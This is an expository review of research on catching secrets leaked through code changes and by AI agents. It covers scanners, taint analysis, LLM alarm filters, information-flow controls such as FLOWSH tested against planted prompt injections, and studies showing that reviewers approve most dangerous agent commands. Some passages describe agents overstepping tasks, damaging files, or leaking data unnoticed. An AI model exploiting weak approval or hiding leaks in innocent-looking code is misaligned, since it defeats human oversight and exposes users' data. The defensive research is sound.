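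Newer evaluations are hard to compare with these. *Detecting Hard-Coded Credentials in Software Repositories via LLMs* (2025) uses another public benchmark, CredData. OpenAI (2026) also uses CredData in the model card for its Privacy Filter, a model that finds sensitive data in text, but scores matching words or passages rather than lines of code. It uses both the original benchmark and a version with corrected labels. *SecretSifter* (2026) presents a scanner for live web traffic. The scanner's developer tested it on applications from a single organisation, already knowing which types of credential occurred there, and warns against treating the recall as an estimate for other organisations. The test data contains real credentials, so outsiders can't repeat the measurement.

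### Scanners that use language models

A language model can consider how code uses a string. GitHub's *Making secret scanning more trustworthy* describes a system in which an existing detector flags possible secrets and a language model checks them. The model receives selected facts from the same file, for instance that the program assigns the string to a variable and later uses it to log in to a database. These facts help it dismiss placeholders and test data.

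GitHub tested the model's check on alerts that customers had confirmed as false, and it dismissed 75.76% of them, against a target of 65%. The test included no real secrets, so it didn't measure how many the model would wrongly dismiss, and a model that dismissed every alert would have scored 100%.

GitHub's *How to evaluate LLMs before production* reports a better-designed test, in which false alarms fell by 95% while recall stayed within a limit the team had set beforehand. GitHub doesn't disclose the limit, and precision can't substitute for it because precision barely changes when a model discards a few real secrets. Suppose a scanner raises 100 alerts, half of them correct, and a model then removes 95% of the false ones. Precision rises from 50% to 95.2% if the model keeps every correct alert, and to 94.7% if it wrongly discards five of the 50 real secrets.

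According to the same article, even real customer data can mislead. A developer may close an alert because the key has been replaced or because the alert was holding up other work, so a closed alert isn't necessarily a false one. Clean test sets, by contrast, are too easy. In real code, the model sometimes assessed the wrong string because a nearby variable had a name that sounded more like a secret.

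In October 2026, GitHub's *Purpose-built model for leaked secret detection* (2026) announced a model built for this task, for use in alerts, checks on pushed code and security reviews by its coding assistant. *GitHub's model for secret detection* (Ozturkler and Fu, 2026) reports that the model raised "weighted acceptance" by 11.5% and cut the median scan time by 86%. Speed matters for checks that developers have to wait for, but neither figure measures the share of secrets the model misses.

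### Push protection

Push protection is GitHub's system for blocking secrets before they reach a repository. This is safer than sending an alert afterwards, since outsiders may copy a key from a public repository within minutes. But a false alarm is more disruptive, because it stops someone's work. GitHub therefore launched the feature in 2022 with only 69 key formats that it could detect accurately.

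GitHub's *Push protection is generally available and free for all public repositories* (2023) reported that push protection prevented 17,000 potential leaks in roughly the first year. GitHub later put the rate at several secrets every minute, or more than a million a year. These totals show heavy use but exclude the secrets that got through.

For *GitHub Repos Exposed 543,699 Credentials. Nobody Revoked Them* (2026), Truffle Security, which develops TruffleHog, searched an August 2025 snapshot of 224 million public repositories and, in July 2026, tested the credentials it found. It found that 543,699 still worked, and half of those had been public for more than two years. Developers had pushed just under 200,000 of the working credentials after GitHub turned push protection on by default.

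Truffle Security estimates that GitHub's push protection roughly halves the rate at which the credentials it recognises reach public code. But 51.8% of the live credentials had a form it doesn't recognise. The company sells a competing product, so it has an interest in showing what GitHub misses. Its count is still strong evidence that the credentials were real, because each one worked when tested. The count probably understates how many secrets leaked, since the snapshot excludes older versions of files and the test excludes keys that their owners had already revoked.

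### Measuring how much leaves

Some researchers measure how much information could be leaving instead of trying to recognise the data. Borders and Prakash argue in *Towards Quantification of Network-Based Information Leaks via HTTP* that DLP tools stop accidental and plain-text leaks but fundamentally cannot identify encrypted ones. Their method predicts a web browser's requests from the pages it has already received, and counts only the difference between the predicted and actual requests. For example, if a page has $n$ links and the user clicks one, the choice can reveal at most $\log_2 n$ bits, however long the link's address is.

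Borders and Prakash tried this on six half-hour browsing sessions. The data left to explain fell to between 0.3% and 6% of the raw volume. On a social network, 1.4 million bytes of requests shrank to about 15,000. That makes a bulk leak much easier to see, but 15,000 bytes could still hold more than 460 keys of 256 bits each. Even the quietest session, reading a blog, left 351 bytes, enough for ten such keys.

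*Quantifying Information Leaks in Outbound Web Traffic* (2009) continued this work. A patent text on the approach, *Method, system and computer program product for comparing or measuring information content*, reports a test with ten users over 30 days, in which 1.6% of the raw volume remained. It sets no alarm threshold, so the result doesn't include a false-positive rate. The method can't measure fully encrypted traffic unless the company can decrypt it.

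*Practical Comprehensive Bounds on Surreptitious Communication Over DNS* (Paxson, Christodorescu and colleagues, 2013) measured how many alarms are raised when looking for hidden data in DNS lookups. DNS, the domain name system, translates names such as example.com into network addresses. A computer's lookups can reach a server run by the name's owner, so the names, types and timing of the lookups can all carry data. Few companies can block DNS, because nearly every internet connection starts with a lookup.

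Their method compresses all the DNS lookups that one computer makes for one domain in a day. The compression is reversible, so the compressed version must still contain any message hidden in the original, and its size is an upper limit on the size of the message. The method runs several compression programs and keeps the smallest result. When the researchers tested it by sending known amounts of data through DNS, the estimates were 5–11% too high.

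Researchers applied the method to 230 billion DNS lookups from real networks and confirmed 59 hidden channels, 57 of them in a large collection of traffic from many internet providers. At the three sites where they could follow individual computers, the method raised an alarm when a computer might have sent more than 4 kilobytes to a domain in a day.

| Site | Days | Domains flagged | Confirmed channels | Flagged in a typical week |
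|---|---|---|---|---|
| Industrial research laboratory | 1,212 | 362 | 0 | 2.0 |
| National research laboratory | 2,565 | 433 | 2 | 1.1 |
| Supercomputer centre | 1,642 | 38 | 0 | 0.15 |

Only two of the 833 flagged domains were confirmed channels, both set up by staff to get free internet access at Wi-Fi hotspots. That is a precision of about 0.2%, and Axelsson expected people to stop trusting alarms even at a much higher precision. But an analyst had at most about two domains a week to check, and could often clear one at a glance because it belonged to a well-known company.

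Catching smaller leaks gives the analyst much more to check. At the industrial laboratory, lowering the threshold from 4,096 to 256 bytes multiplied the workload by about 50. A 256-bit key is only 32 bytes. If the trend that Paxson and colleagues measured continued down to that size, the laboratory would have to check about 1,600 domains a week. Their guarantee also doesn't cover a leak spread thinly over many domains or computers.

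Neither method works well on the text of a pull request. Borders and Prakash can discount most of a web request because the browser's rules and earlier pages determine it. They point out that this would not work for e-mail, which is mostly free text. A diff is similar because its author chooses most of the content. Measuring traffic is more useful for monitoring the merged program as it runs, particularly if the program normally sends little.

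### Plain leaks and hidden leaks

Benchmarks for secret scanners measure accidental leaks because researchers build them by searching public repositories for strings that look like secrets and having people label the results. OpenAI describes its CredData test as a measure of how well the model finds credentials "accidentally checked into a codebase". All the secrets in SecretBench are in plain text. Its candidates also include 66,690 random strings and harmless IDs, and labellers marked over 99% of them as not secret. The labellers could not have known if one of those strings was an encrypted password.

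Gitleaks' recall of 88% doesn't apply to encrypted secrets, or to changes that contain no secret, only code that will fetch one later. A scanner that flags random-looking strings might catch some encrypted secrets, but it would also flag commit IDs and other harmless codes.

Vendors can reply that plain leaks are most of the real problem. GitHub calls leaked secrets one of the most common causes of security incidents. *Secret protection must scale with software* (Havens, 2026) argues that developers are producing code faster than they can protect it, not that they are becoming more careless. The half a million working credentials that Truffle Security found suggest that plain leaks are very common. These leaks are also dangerous, because anyone who finds a working key can use it. A scanner is therefore a sensible purchase for most companies, even if it never catches a deliberate leak.

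The same data can't show that hidden leaks are rare, though. Truffle Security and GitHub both count only what their scanners detect, so a well-hidden secret would not appear in either total. Suppose a scanner finds 88% of plain leaks and no hidden ones. If a share $h$ of leaks is hidden, its overall recall is $0.88(1-h)$, which is 87% when one leak in a hundred is hidden and 44% when half are. The scanner's alerts would look the same in both cases. To measure performance on hidden leaks, testers would have to plant disguised secrets and include harmless random strings to count false alarms.

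## How well program analysis follows a secret through code

Taint tracking can catch an encoded key that a secret scanner would miss, as long as the tool can follow every step from where the program reads the key to where the key could leave.

### Following a key to a log

An analyst gives the tool lists of sources, sinks and sanitisers. A source is a place where sensitive data enters the program, such as a function that reads a key from the settings. A sink is a place where data could leave, such as a network request or a log. A sanitiser is a step that makes data safe to release, such as a function that replaces most of a key with asterisks.

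Suppose a program fetches weather forecasts and logs each connection, and its developer carelessly includes the key in the log message.

| Step | What the program does | What the tool records |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | Reads the weather service's key from the settings | The key is tainted, because it came from a source |
| 2 | Joins the words "Connecting with key" to the key | The message is tainted, because part of it is tainted |
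| 3 | Writes the message to the log | Alarm, because tainted data has reached a sink |

Under the rule in step 2, the result of any operation is tainted if any of its inputs is. If the program encoded the key before step 2, the encoded version would therefore be tainted too, and the tool would still report a leak. If the program masked the key with a listed sanitiser, the tool would remove the taint mark and report nothing. It would also report nothing if the analyst had forgotten to list the log as a sink.

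If the analyst lists encryption as a sanitiser, the tool will miss encrypted data sent to an outsider who can decrypt it. Otherwise, the tool will flag every encrypted backup.

### Reading the code or watching it run

Static analysis reads code without running it. It can consider every path through a program, including ones that rarely run, but it has to approximate what the program will do. *Sifting the Noise* (Xiong and Zhang, 2026) gives an example of a program that stores a user's input and a fixed piece of text in the same table under different names, then retrieves only the fixed text and uses it in a system command. Two widely used static tools, CodeQL and Semgrep, raise a false alarm because they don't track which entry the program retrieved.

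Dynamic analysis examines the program as it runs, so it would show that the command contained only the fixed text. But it covers only the paths that run, so a test on a developer's laptop won't reveal a flow that happens only on the production server. Running untrusted code also requires someone to maintain a secure, isolated environment. Static analysis is therefore easier to apply to a pull request before anyone has run the code.

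Developers use both kinds mainly to find injection flaws, in which untrusted input reaches a dangerous operation such as a database command. They can look for leaks with the same method by changing the sources and sinks. Most public test results are for injection, so they are indirect evidence about leaks.

### Explicit and implicit flows

The weather program's key reaches the log through an explicit flow, in which a program copies a secret or computes something from it. In an implicit flow, the secret affects what the program does next, and an observer learns something about the secret from the result. For example, when a password checker rejects a guess, the observer learns that the password is something else, although the reply contains no part of it.

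To catch implicit flows, a tool treats any visible behavior after a secret-dependent choice as possibly revealing the secret. This can establish noninterference, but it also raises a false alarm when the program does the same thing whichever way the choice goes. Unexpected errors cause many more false alarms. Almost any line of a Java program could in principle fail and stop the program, and an outsider might notice. The tool has to report a possible leak unless it can prove that the line cannot fail.

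*Implicit Flows*, by King, Hicks and colleagues, measured false alarms from a static tool that tracks both explicit and implicit flows. The researchers ran it on three login methods and three cryptographic functions, with passwords, keys and similar data labelled secret and outputs labelled public. They then checked by hand whether each reported path could occur.

| Kind of flow | Alarms | False alarms | Share false |
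|---|---|---|---|
| Explicit | 17 | 0 | 0% |
| Implicit, through ordinary choices | 46 | 14 | 30% |
| Implicit, through five common runtime errors | 757 | 706 | 93% |
| All implicit | 870 | 725 | 83% |

Ignoring implicit flows would have removed every false alarm, but also 145 of the 162 true ones. However, King and colleagues counted an alarm as true if the path could occur, even if it did no harm. Most of the true implicit flows were technical violations, such as the size of an encrypted output depending on the size of the secret input. They recommend checking explicit flows first, then implicit flows through ordinary choices, and finally those through errors.

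That order makes sense for accidental leaks, which are usually explicit. It is less reassuring when someone is trying to avoid detection, because a tool that tracks only explicit flows can't rule out leaks through other flows.

### Benchmarks of taint tools

The OWASP Benchmark is a set of 2,740 small Java web programs, 1,415 with a planted flaw and 1,325 without. Xiong and Zhang ran four static tools on it, using each tool's default rules. *Scalable Language Agnostic Taint Tracking using Explicit Data Dependencies* (2025) reports results for three of the same tools on smaller sets of test cases. Each cell below gives the share of real flaws or flows found, then the share of harmless cases flagged.

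| Test set | CodeQL | Joern | Semgrep |
|---|---|---|---|
| Securibench Micro | 68% / 30% | 83% / 30% | not tested |
| Thorat | 58% / 15% | 68% / 32% | 38% / 29% |
| securibench-micro.js | 73% / 30% | 79% / 14% | 4% / 2% |
| OWASP Benchmark | 97% / 68% | 8% / 7% | 90% / 75% |

Joern found about four-fifths of the flows in two of the small sets but only 8% of the flaws in the OWASP Benchmark. Xiong and Zhang suggest that Joern's default rules cover too little. A tool's score therefore reflects its lists of sources and sinks as well as its ability to follow data. This matters for leaks because a company has to add its own secrets and exits to those lists.

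The fourth tool, SonarQube, flagged 96% of the flawed programs and 95% of the harmless ones, so its alerts were almost useless for telling the two apart. The rates are this high partly because Xiong and Zhang counted a program as flagged if the tool raised any alert on its test code, even for a different flaw. Some of the benchmark's 11 categories, such as weak encryption, don't involve following data, and none covers secrets leaving a program.

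*Datadog Code Security achieves 100 percent accuracy in OWASP Benchmark* (Vicente and Engel, 2024) reports that Datadog's dynamic tool did far better, finding every flaw without a false alarm. The benchmark suits dynamic analysis because it is a working application in which every test case can run. Few real projects have tests that exercise every path, and a new pull request may add paths that no test covers.

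Results on realistic AI-written programs are worse. *Static Analysis Guidance for Secure LLM Code Generation* (2026) compares static tools' warnings with the results of attacks on web applications written by language models. Semgrep flagged 32.4% of the exploitable applications written by one DeepSeek model. Across the study, the tools' warnings were barely more likely than chance to point to insecure code.

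Language models may be better than established tools at following data through code. *Towards LLM-Enhanced Android Taint Analysis* (2026) reports results on DroidBench, a set of 190 Android test cases. The established tool FlowDroid found 42% of the known flows with 83% precision, while the better of two analyses based on language models found 95% with 96% precision. But DroidBench is public and widely used, so the models may have seen some of its cases in training.

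### Filtering alarms with a language model

A language model can also review a static tool's alarms and dismiss the false ones. *Using LLMs to filter out false positives from static code analysis*, by Maring and Qian, describes how Datadog developed such a filter. The model receives a finding with the surrounding code and judges whether the flaw is real. Datadog's engineers tried different models, prompts and settings on the OWASP Benchmark, and found that prompts that removed more false alarms also risked dismissing real flaws. Datadog chose a compromise but published no error rates for it.

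Delange and Shah, in *Introducing our open source AI-native SAST*, later reported part of the missing data. Datadog's rules and filter together found 63% of the benchmark's SQL injection flaws and 59% of its command injection flaws. A newer scanner, in which a language model looks for the flaws itself, found 86% and 90%. Delange and Shah give no false-positive rate for either system, so the newer scanner's gain may have come with more false alarms. Datadog had also tuned the filter on this benchmark, so the filter may do worse on other code.

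In Xiong and Zhang's study, at least one of four tools flagged 98.3% of the harmless programs. An agent using Claude Sonnet 4, which could open other files in the project, reduced that share to 6.3% but also wrongly dismissed 22% of the real flaws. The share dismissed was about 1% for SQL injection and 2% for command injection, but more than 75% for both weak encryption and weak hashing.

Leaks, like injection flaws, involve data moving from a source to a sink, so the filter might wrongly discard few of them too. The remaining false alarms are a bigger problem. If 6.3% of harmless pull requests still raised an alarm, a company with 10,000 of them a week would have to check about 630.

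On 50 real CodeQL alerts from Java projects, the choice of model mattered more. GPT-5, running in the OpenHands agent framework, recognised 93% of the false alarms but dismissed two-thirds of the real flaws. DeepSeek Chat in the same framework dismissed no real flaws but recognised only 39% of the false alarms. These models date from 2025, and newer ones may do better.

The filter also needs access to more than the flagged file. In a separate test on C and C++ projects, accuracy fell from 96% to 44% when Xiong and Zhang stopped the agent from following code into other files. A reviewer who sees only a diff may have the same difficulty.

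### Scanners for the Python package index

The Python Package Index (PyPI) is a public library of reusable software, and attackers sometimes upload packages that steal data. In 2020, PyPI began a trial of automatic, rule-based malware checks, but administrators had switched them off by 2022. That year, *A Benchmark Comparison of Python Malware Detection Approaches* (Vu, Newman and Meyers, 2022) tested the checks alongside two other rule-based scanners.

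The three scanners flagged between 15% and 97% of harmless packages, depending on the scanner, the packages and the files it searched. When PyPI's own checks searched all Python files, they flagged 86% of malicious packages and 94% of popular harmless ones. Popular packages contain far more code, so a simple rule has more chances to match.

Vu and colleagues also interviewed two people from PyPI's maintainer community and an academic researcher. They concluded that even a false-positive rate of 0.01%, or two false alarms among 20,000 new releases a week, was too high, and that administrators wanted at most 0.001%. Administrators were willing to spend only about 20 minutes a week on malware reports, and removing roughly 20 malicious packages a week already took that long. They were much more tolerant of missed malware, because they wanted to remove common, low-effort attacks and expected sophisticated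 attackers to get past any scanner.

Newer scanners combine program analysis with machine learning, and researchers have tried several on live uploads. *MalGuard* (2025) covers about five weeks of PyPI packages. *One Detector Fits All* (Montaruli, Compagna and colleagues, 2025) reports a 37-day trial. *PyFEX* (2026) describes a 90-day trial of a scanner that explores many paths through a program and uses a language model to assess the results.

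| Scanner | Packages scanned | Flagged | Malicious | Precision |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| *MalGuard* | 64,348 | 144 | 113 | 78% |
| Montaruli and colleagues | 91,949 | about 172 | about 92 | 53% |
| *PyFEX* | not stated | 222 | 212 | 95% |

The first two had false-positive rates of about 0.05% and 0.09%, far below 15% but still 50 to 90 times the rate PyPI's administrators wanted. Companies can accept a higher rate because they check fewer packages. When Montaruli and colleagues set their detector to a nominal 10% false-positive rate for 1,596 packages used by a software company, it raised only 1.24 false alarms a day.

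As with secret scanners, these counts exclude whatever the tools missed. A pull request may also be harder to judge than a package. Attackers often create a package solely to do harm, whereas the leaking lines in a pull request can be part of a useful change to a trusted project.

### Information-flow control for agents

Information-flow control (IFC) tracks data and either blocks forbidden flows or asks someone to approve them. It is hard to apply to AI agents because a language model can summarise or translate what it reads, leaving no visible link between input and output. The cautious solution is to assume that everything the model has read affects everything it writes, but then almost all the model's output soon becomes tainted.

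Some systems keep sensitive or untrusted data away from the model that plans the work. *Rethinking Access Control for AI Agents* (2026) describes one called CaMeL, which separates planning from data processing. A program tracks which values depend on which and checks the rules before the agent uses a tool. *The Attack and Defense Landscape of Agentic AI* (2026) finds that such methods reduce excess tainting but add substantial running time.

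*Ghost in the Agent* (Cai, Wen and Tang, 2026) presents NeuroTaint, a tool for working out after an agent's run which inputs influenced its actions. NeuroTaint reads the log of the run and compares the data at each sink with earlier inputs, by wording and by meaning. If it finds no match, it uses a language model to judge whether the agent would have taken the same action without the input. On 400 scenarios, 200 of which contained a real flow, it found 187 of the flows and raised 16 false alarms. A simpler method modelled on FIDES, an earlier information-flow control system, found 108 and raised 106 false alarms.

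Cai and colleagues built both the tool and the benchmark, so the comparison may favour their design. A false-positive rate of 8% is too high for checking thousands of routine actions. Cai and colleagues explicitly exclude steganography that preserves a text's apparent meaning. The tool reads completed logs, so it can only report leaks after they happen.

*FLOWSH* (Kim, Trampert and colleagues, 2026) presents a system that can stop a data leak. It controls the shell, the program through which an agent runs commands, and labels each file with the people allowed to read it. If Ann, Ben and Cara may read one file and Ben, Cara and Dan may read another, anything a command derives from both may go only to Ben and Cara. FLOWSH checks network requests before sending them and holds back file changes until the command has finished.

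The researchers tested it on 17 office tasks and the 89 command-line tasks in Terminal-Bench. They compared it with an unrestricted sandbox that asked for approval whenever it couldn't guarantee an action was safe.

| Tasks | System | Completed | Approval requests per completed task |
|---|---|---|---|
| Office | Unrestricted sandbox | 96% | 6.7 |
| Office | FLOWSH | 88% | 1.2 |
| Terminal-Bench | Unrestricted sandbox | 78% | 9.7 |
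| Terminal-Bench | FLOWSH | 68% | 0.4 |

They also planted malicious instructions in material the agent would read, and assumed the attacker controlled everything the model wrote from then on. With nobody to approve requests, none of 40 attacks succeeded against FLOWSH, while all 51 succeeded in the unrestricted sandbox. This is strong evidence because it doesn't depend on the model resisting the instructions. But FLOWSH completed only 59% of the office tasks in this mode, and only 6 of 27 runs that combined untrusted and confidential data.

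Some of the blocked actions were harmless. FLOWSH assigns one label to a whole command, so if a command opens a confidential file and then contacts a website for an unrelated reason, the request can count as a leak. The approval figures assume that the approver never makes a mistake, and Kim and colleagues have not tested whether the information FLOWSH provides helps real people decide.

Two features of the tested rules limit their use against leaks in code changes. The rules let an agent that has read only trusted material send confidential data anywhere, so they would not stop one that leaks data by accident or for its own reasons. Kim and colleagues note that removing this exception would cover such cases but lead to more approval requests. The rules also let the agent write to most files in its working folder, whatever it has read. FLOWSH controls what the agent's own commands send but,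 like Claude Code's auto mode, doesn't follow the finished code to the company's servers.

*AOHP* (2026) tracks private data within an Android device's operating system. Marks stay attached to the data when it is copied or transformed, and the system checks them before the data is displayed, stored or sent.

### When a real flow is allowed

Even a perfect taint tracker would report many flows that the company wants. The weather program, for example, has to send its key to the weather service to get a forecast. The tracker can correctly report that the key reaches the network, but someone still has to decide whether that destination may receive it.

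Logging, telemetry and error reporting can also expose sensitive data. Telemetry is data about a program's use or performance that the program sends to its developers or operators, and it may include account names or addresses. An error report may contain whatever was in memory when the program crashed, including a password. King and colleagues mention the tool Scrash, which uses flow analysis to find sensitive data that should be removed from crash reports. Removing this data makes the reports safer to send, but a company may permit some personal data in them because its engineers need it to find the fault.

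Package scanners can flag code for behavior that legitimate software shares with malware. *LLM-Enhanced Hierarchical Heterogeneous Graph Representation Learning for Malicious Python Package Detection* (2026) describes a four-month trial in which PyPI's security team confirmed 19 of 32 reported packages as malicious. The other 13 had raised suspicion through network traffic that legitimate software kits also produce. Of *MalGuard*'s 31 false alarms, 25 were demonstration packages that used functions common in malware.

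The information needed to decide whether an alarm is real may not be in the code. Maring's *Reduce SAST false positives with agentic evaluation and Bits Memories* gives the example of two teams with different rules for outgoing web addresses. One accepts any address that has passed a central check, while the other requires a check close to where the program uses the address. Datadog's filter can now use written notes about such rules. The notes help only if they are correct, and a team that routinely dismisses one kind of alarm could cause the filter to miss a real leak of that kind.

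FLOWSH records permission more exactly, using lists of permitted readers, but these can still be too coarse. It assigns one label to each network destination, so it can't distinguish a private repository from a public one on the same code host.

A team could compare the flows before and after a pull request and review only the new ones, so it wouldn't have to approve the weather program's connection every time. This would catch a new log line that records a key, but not a change in who can read the log, for example if the company starts sending its logs to an outside monitoring service without changing the program.

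## Experiments on what human reviewers notice

A tool that compares data flows can point a reviewer to a new log line that records a secret. Without one, a team relies on someone noticing the line in the diff. *Less is More* (Braz, Aeberhard and colleagues, 2022) measured how often people do.

### A password in a log

Researchers asked 150 people, most with at least three years of professional experience, to review a 160-line change that let users register for a web service. The researchers had planted two flaws in it. If a database query failed, the program wrote the query to a log, including the user's email address and unencrypted password. The program also protected passwords with MD5, an outdated method that attackers can break. Two security engineers who tried the task beforehand found both flaws.

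One group received no instructions about security. The researchers told everyone else to look for security problems, and gave some of them a checklist of either 22 general items or seven items relevant to this change.

| Instructions | Reviewers | Found the password leak | Found the use of MD5 |
|---|---|---|---|
| None about security | 33 | 1 (3%) | 7 (21%) |
| Look for security problems | 41 | 19 (46%) | 25 (61%) |
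| The same, with 22-item checklist | 35 | 16 (46%) | 20 (57%) |
| The same, with 7-item checklist | 41 | 19 (46%) | 28 (68%) |

(The paper prints the last figure as 61%, but 28 of 41 is 68%.)

Telling people to look for security problems had a very large effect. The checklists had no significant effect beyond that, although they included items about both flaws. The groups were so small that the experiment could have missed a gain of 20 percentage points.

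The only uninstructed reviewer who found the leak worked at a bank that sends its staff warnings about card numbers in logs. The most common explanation from those who missed it was that they had concentrated on something other than security, such as the code's structure. Among all participants, those whose reviews were longer were more likely to find the leak, while years of professional experience made no significant difference.

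More than half of the people who were looking for security problems still missed an undisguised password leak in a short change. A maintainer who knows the project might do better, but a deliberately hidden leak should be harder to find. Adding reviewers would help, but people tend to miss the same difficult things. Three reviewers who each miss the leak 54% of the time would therefore probably all miss it more often than the roughly 16% expected if their misses were independent.

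Every participant reviewed the flawed change, so the experiment can't show how often reviewers would flag a harmless one. If a company told all its reviewers to look for leaks, they would probably catch more of them but also raise more false alarms.

### Familiar and unfamiliar flaws

Detection also depends heavily on the type of flaw. In an earlier experiment, Braz, Fregnan and colleagues (*Why Don't Developers Detect Improper Input Validation?*, 2021) gave 146 people a code change with one of two flaws and didn't mention security. One was SQL injection, a textbook flaw that lets a user's input alter a database command. The other was a missing check on a number, which let users gain an advantage by entering a negative value. Both flaws come from trusting a user's input, and the diff contained enough information to find either.

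Reviewers noticed SQL injection much more often (52 of 80, or 65%) than the missing check (14 of 66, or 21%, though printed as 18% in the text). The researchers then told everyone that the change contained a vulnerability, without naming it, and let those who had missed it look again.

| Flaw | Found at first | Found after the warning | Never found |
|---|---|---|---|
| SQL injection | 52 of 80 | 13 | 15 (19%) |
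| Missing check on a number | 14 of 66 | 7 | 45 (68%) |

The warning helped mainly with the flaw that people already knew. Some reviewers who missed the other flaw said they had mistaken an ordinary bug in the same change for the vulnerability. This suggests that in real reviews, too, someone who finds a minor problem may think the review is done.

In the two experiments, uninstructed reviewers found one flaw 65% of the time and another 3% of the time, so there is no single human miss rate to compare with a tool's. A leak through a plausible-looking network request may be more like the missing check than like SQL injection, because the reviewer has to work out what could go wrong instead of recognising a known pattern. Reviewers at work also get no reliable warning that a change is flawed, and nearly all the changes they see are harmless.

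### Reviewing code from an AI

Newer studies test whether people review code differently when they believe an AI wrote it. In *Same Scrutiny, More Time*, Khojah, Gomes de Oliveira Neto and colleagues (2026) tracked the eye movements of 32 software practitioners as they reviewed four short Python files. People had written all the code, but the researchers labelled some sections as the work of a fictional AI tool and showed the prompt that had supposedly produced them.

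Participants spent longer looking at labelled code, up to 60% longer for the more complex sections. But their eyes moved across it in jumps as large as those for unlabelled code, which the researchers interpret as no change in thoroughness. The files contained planted faults, but the study didn't measure whether anyone found them, so it's unknown whether the extra time improved detection.

Fourteen of the 32 reviewers used the prompt in their review, either as background or as a requirement to check the code against. This is a sensible way to find code that fails to do what the developer asked, but it is less suited to finding code that does everything asked and also leaks data.

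In *Human Reviewers' Attitudes Toward LLM-generated Security Patches*, Iannone, Camporese and colleagues (2026) studied what makes people accept a code change. They showed 125 participants, 111 of them master's students, two LLM-written fixes for each of four real vulnerabilities. After participants chose a fix, the researchers falsely told them that a person had written one of the two and let them choose again. Some switched to the supposedly human fix, but most ignored the information.

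Participants also preferred fixes that preserved existing functions, looked easy to install and came with a clear explanation of how they worked. None of these qualities rules out a leak. A language model can write a clear explanation for a harmful change as easily as for a useful one.

How carefully people review agents' work outside experiments is harder to establish. In a survey of 115 practitioners reported in *Let the Agent Do It?* (Salerno, Gao and colleagues, 2026), 73.9% said they manually review an agent's changes. The paper also cites earlier research that found projects merged AI-co-authored pull requests faster than human-only ones, with fewer recorded comments and reviews. Reviewers may have examined the AI-co-authored changes less carefully, but those changes may also have been simpler.

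### Approving an agent's commands

People usually review a diff after the agent has finished. Many agents also ask for permission as they work, for example before running a command. In August 2026, Anthropic published an experiment on how well people use these requests to stop dangerous actions.

A research vendor recruited 1,053 paid testers for a coding study in a specially built environment. The testers knew they were being evaluated, but not on which behaviour. Partway through each session, the text of one permission prompt was replaced with a clearly dangerous command, and the vendor recorded whether the tester approved it. Nothing dangerous ran if they did. Anthropic then gave the same commands to the classifier that replaces permission prompts in Claude Code's auto mode.

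The testers blocked 143 of the commands (13.6%), and the classifier blocked 937 (89%). The classifier blocked 800 commands that the testers approved, while the testers blocked only six that the classifier allowed.

| | Classifier blocked | Classifier allowed |
|---|---|---|
| Tester blocked | 137 | 6 |
| Tester approved | 800 | 110 |

Using both the testers and the classifier would have stopped 943 commands (89.6%), barely more than the classifier alone. The testers were worse at catching the commands that the classifier missed, stopping only 5% of them, compared with 15% of the commands it blocked.

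Testers caught the dangerous prompt about 17% of the time early in a session and about 5% of the time after 50 or more prompts. Fatigue is a likely cause, but Anthropic doesn't say whether it randomized the dangerous prompt's position. If it didn't, some of the drop may have come from differences between testers, since people who approve everything quickly also get through more prompts.

The testers had no project or customer data to protect, which may have made them less careful than developers at work. But developers who have used an agent for months may be more used to clicking "approve". Anthropic was also testing its own product and announced the results while making auto mode the default. The gap is too large for modest bias to explain, but its exact size depends on which commands Anthropic considered clearly dangerous.

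The comparison covers only dangerous commands, so it gives no false-positive rate for either side. In ordinary use, Claude Code users reject 3% of permission prompts. If nearly all those prompts are harmless, people's false-positive rate can't be much above 3%.

A company also can't use the 13.6% figure to estimate how often its reviewers would find a leak in a diff. *Reframing LLM Agent Security as an Agent-Human Interaction Problem* (2026) notes that most approval prompts in deployed products show a raw command on a single line, while previews of file edits show much more. A diff reviewer therefore has more information, but also more to read. The result for uninstructed reviewers of the password leak was even lower, at 3%.

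### Approval fatigue

Approval fatigue is the tendency to stop examining requests after seeing too many of them. According to Anthropic, users approve 97% of permission prompts in Claude Code but reject 39% of the plans the agent presents before starting work.

Neither figure measures how well users detect dangerous actions. If one command in 10,000 were dangerous, a perfect reviewer would approve 99.99% of all commands. Users may also reject a plan because they prefer another approach, not because it is unsafe. The contrast does show that the same users are willing to push back when an agent presents a decision they understand and have an opinion about.

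Users' settings are stronger evidence that they find the prompts a burden. As of June 2026, about half of active command-line users had created a rule that lets some shell commands run without a prompt. Most of those rules were broad enough to permit almost anything. A quarter of interactive sessions started with permission checks turned off.

Practitioners describe the same habits. Of the 107 people who answered Salerno and colleagues' questions about permission requests, 47.7% said they read the requests carefully, 33.6% skimmed them and 20.6% approved them by default (respondents could choose more than one answer). A third said they had become less careful over time. One interviewee said, "There's no way that I can actually go through all the permission requests."

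The survey also found that 76.6% of respondents look more carefully at requests to write, delete or gain higher privileges, while 98.1% are more willing to grant read-only access. This helps prevent damage to files, but every leak begins with access to a secret, and a request to read a file may be the last prompt a user sees before the agent has the secret. Most respondents said they would never grant access to sensitive data, but a short prompt doesn't always show that a file contains any.

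*Don't Let AI Agents YOLO Your Files* (2026) examined 290 reports of agents damaging users' files. Weak user review contributed to 105 of them. In 80 of these, the user had allowed actions to run without review, and in 31 the approval prompt didn't show what the command would do (some reports fell into both groups). For example, a command to run a setup script looks routine, but approving it permits whatever the script contains, which the user can see only by opening the script.

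People can do better when the requests are few and easy to understand. In *Do User-Authored Permission Policies Improve Protection Against AI Agent Overreach?*, Yan (2026) asked 113 people outside the software industry to supervise a simulated assistant through 18 everyday actions. Seven of these actions went beyond the assigned task, such as buying travel insurance or reading private messages. The 34 participants who had to decide on every action blocked 59.6% of the unrequested actions and about 6% of the requested ones.

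That is far better than 13.6%, perhaps partly because more than a third of the actions were unwanted. The studies differ in too many other ways to isolate this effect, since Yan's participants read only 18 plain descriptions of familiar activities. Even so, about a third of participants let the assistant read their bank transactions when they hadn't asked it to.

Setting rules in advance didn't solve the problem. Participants who could choose "allow", "ask" or "never" for each type of action chose "ask" for 81% of their rules, then approved two-thirds of the unrequested actions they were asked about. Their blocking rate for these actions was about 20 percentage points lower than that of people who had to decide on every action.

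### Code written to mislead

The flaws in the code-review experiments looked like ordinary mistakes, but the Underhanded C Contest invited programmers to write clear, innocent-looking C code that secretly did something harmful. Its organisers listed leaking information to an eavesdropper as one possible challenge. According to *International contest asks hackers to write 'evil' code* (2015), the purpose was to raise awareness. The contest shows that readable code can mislead readers, but it doesn't measure how often this happens.

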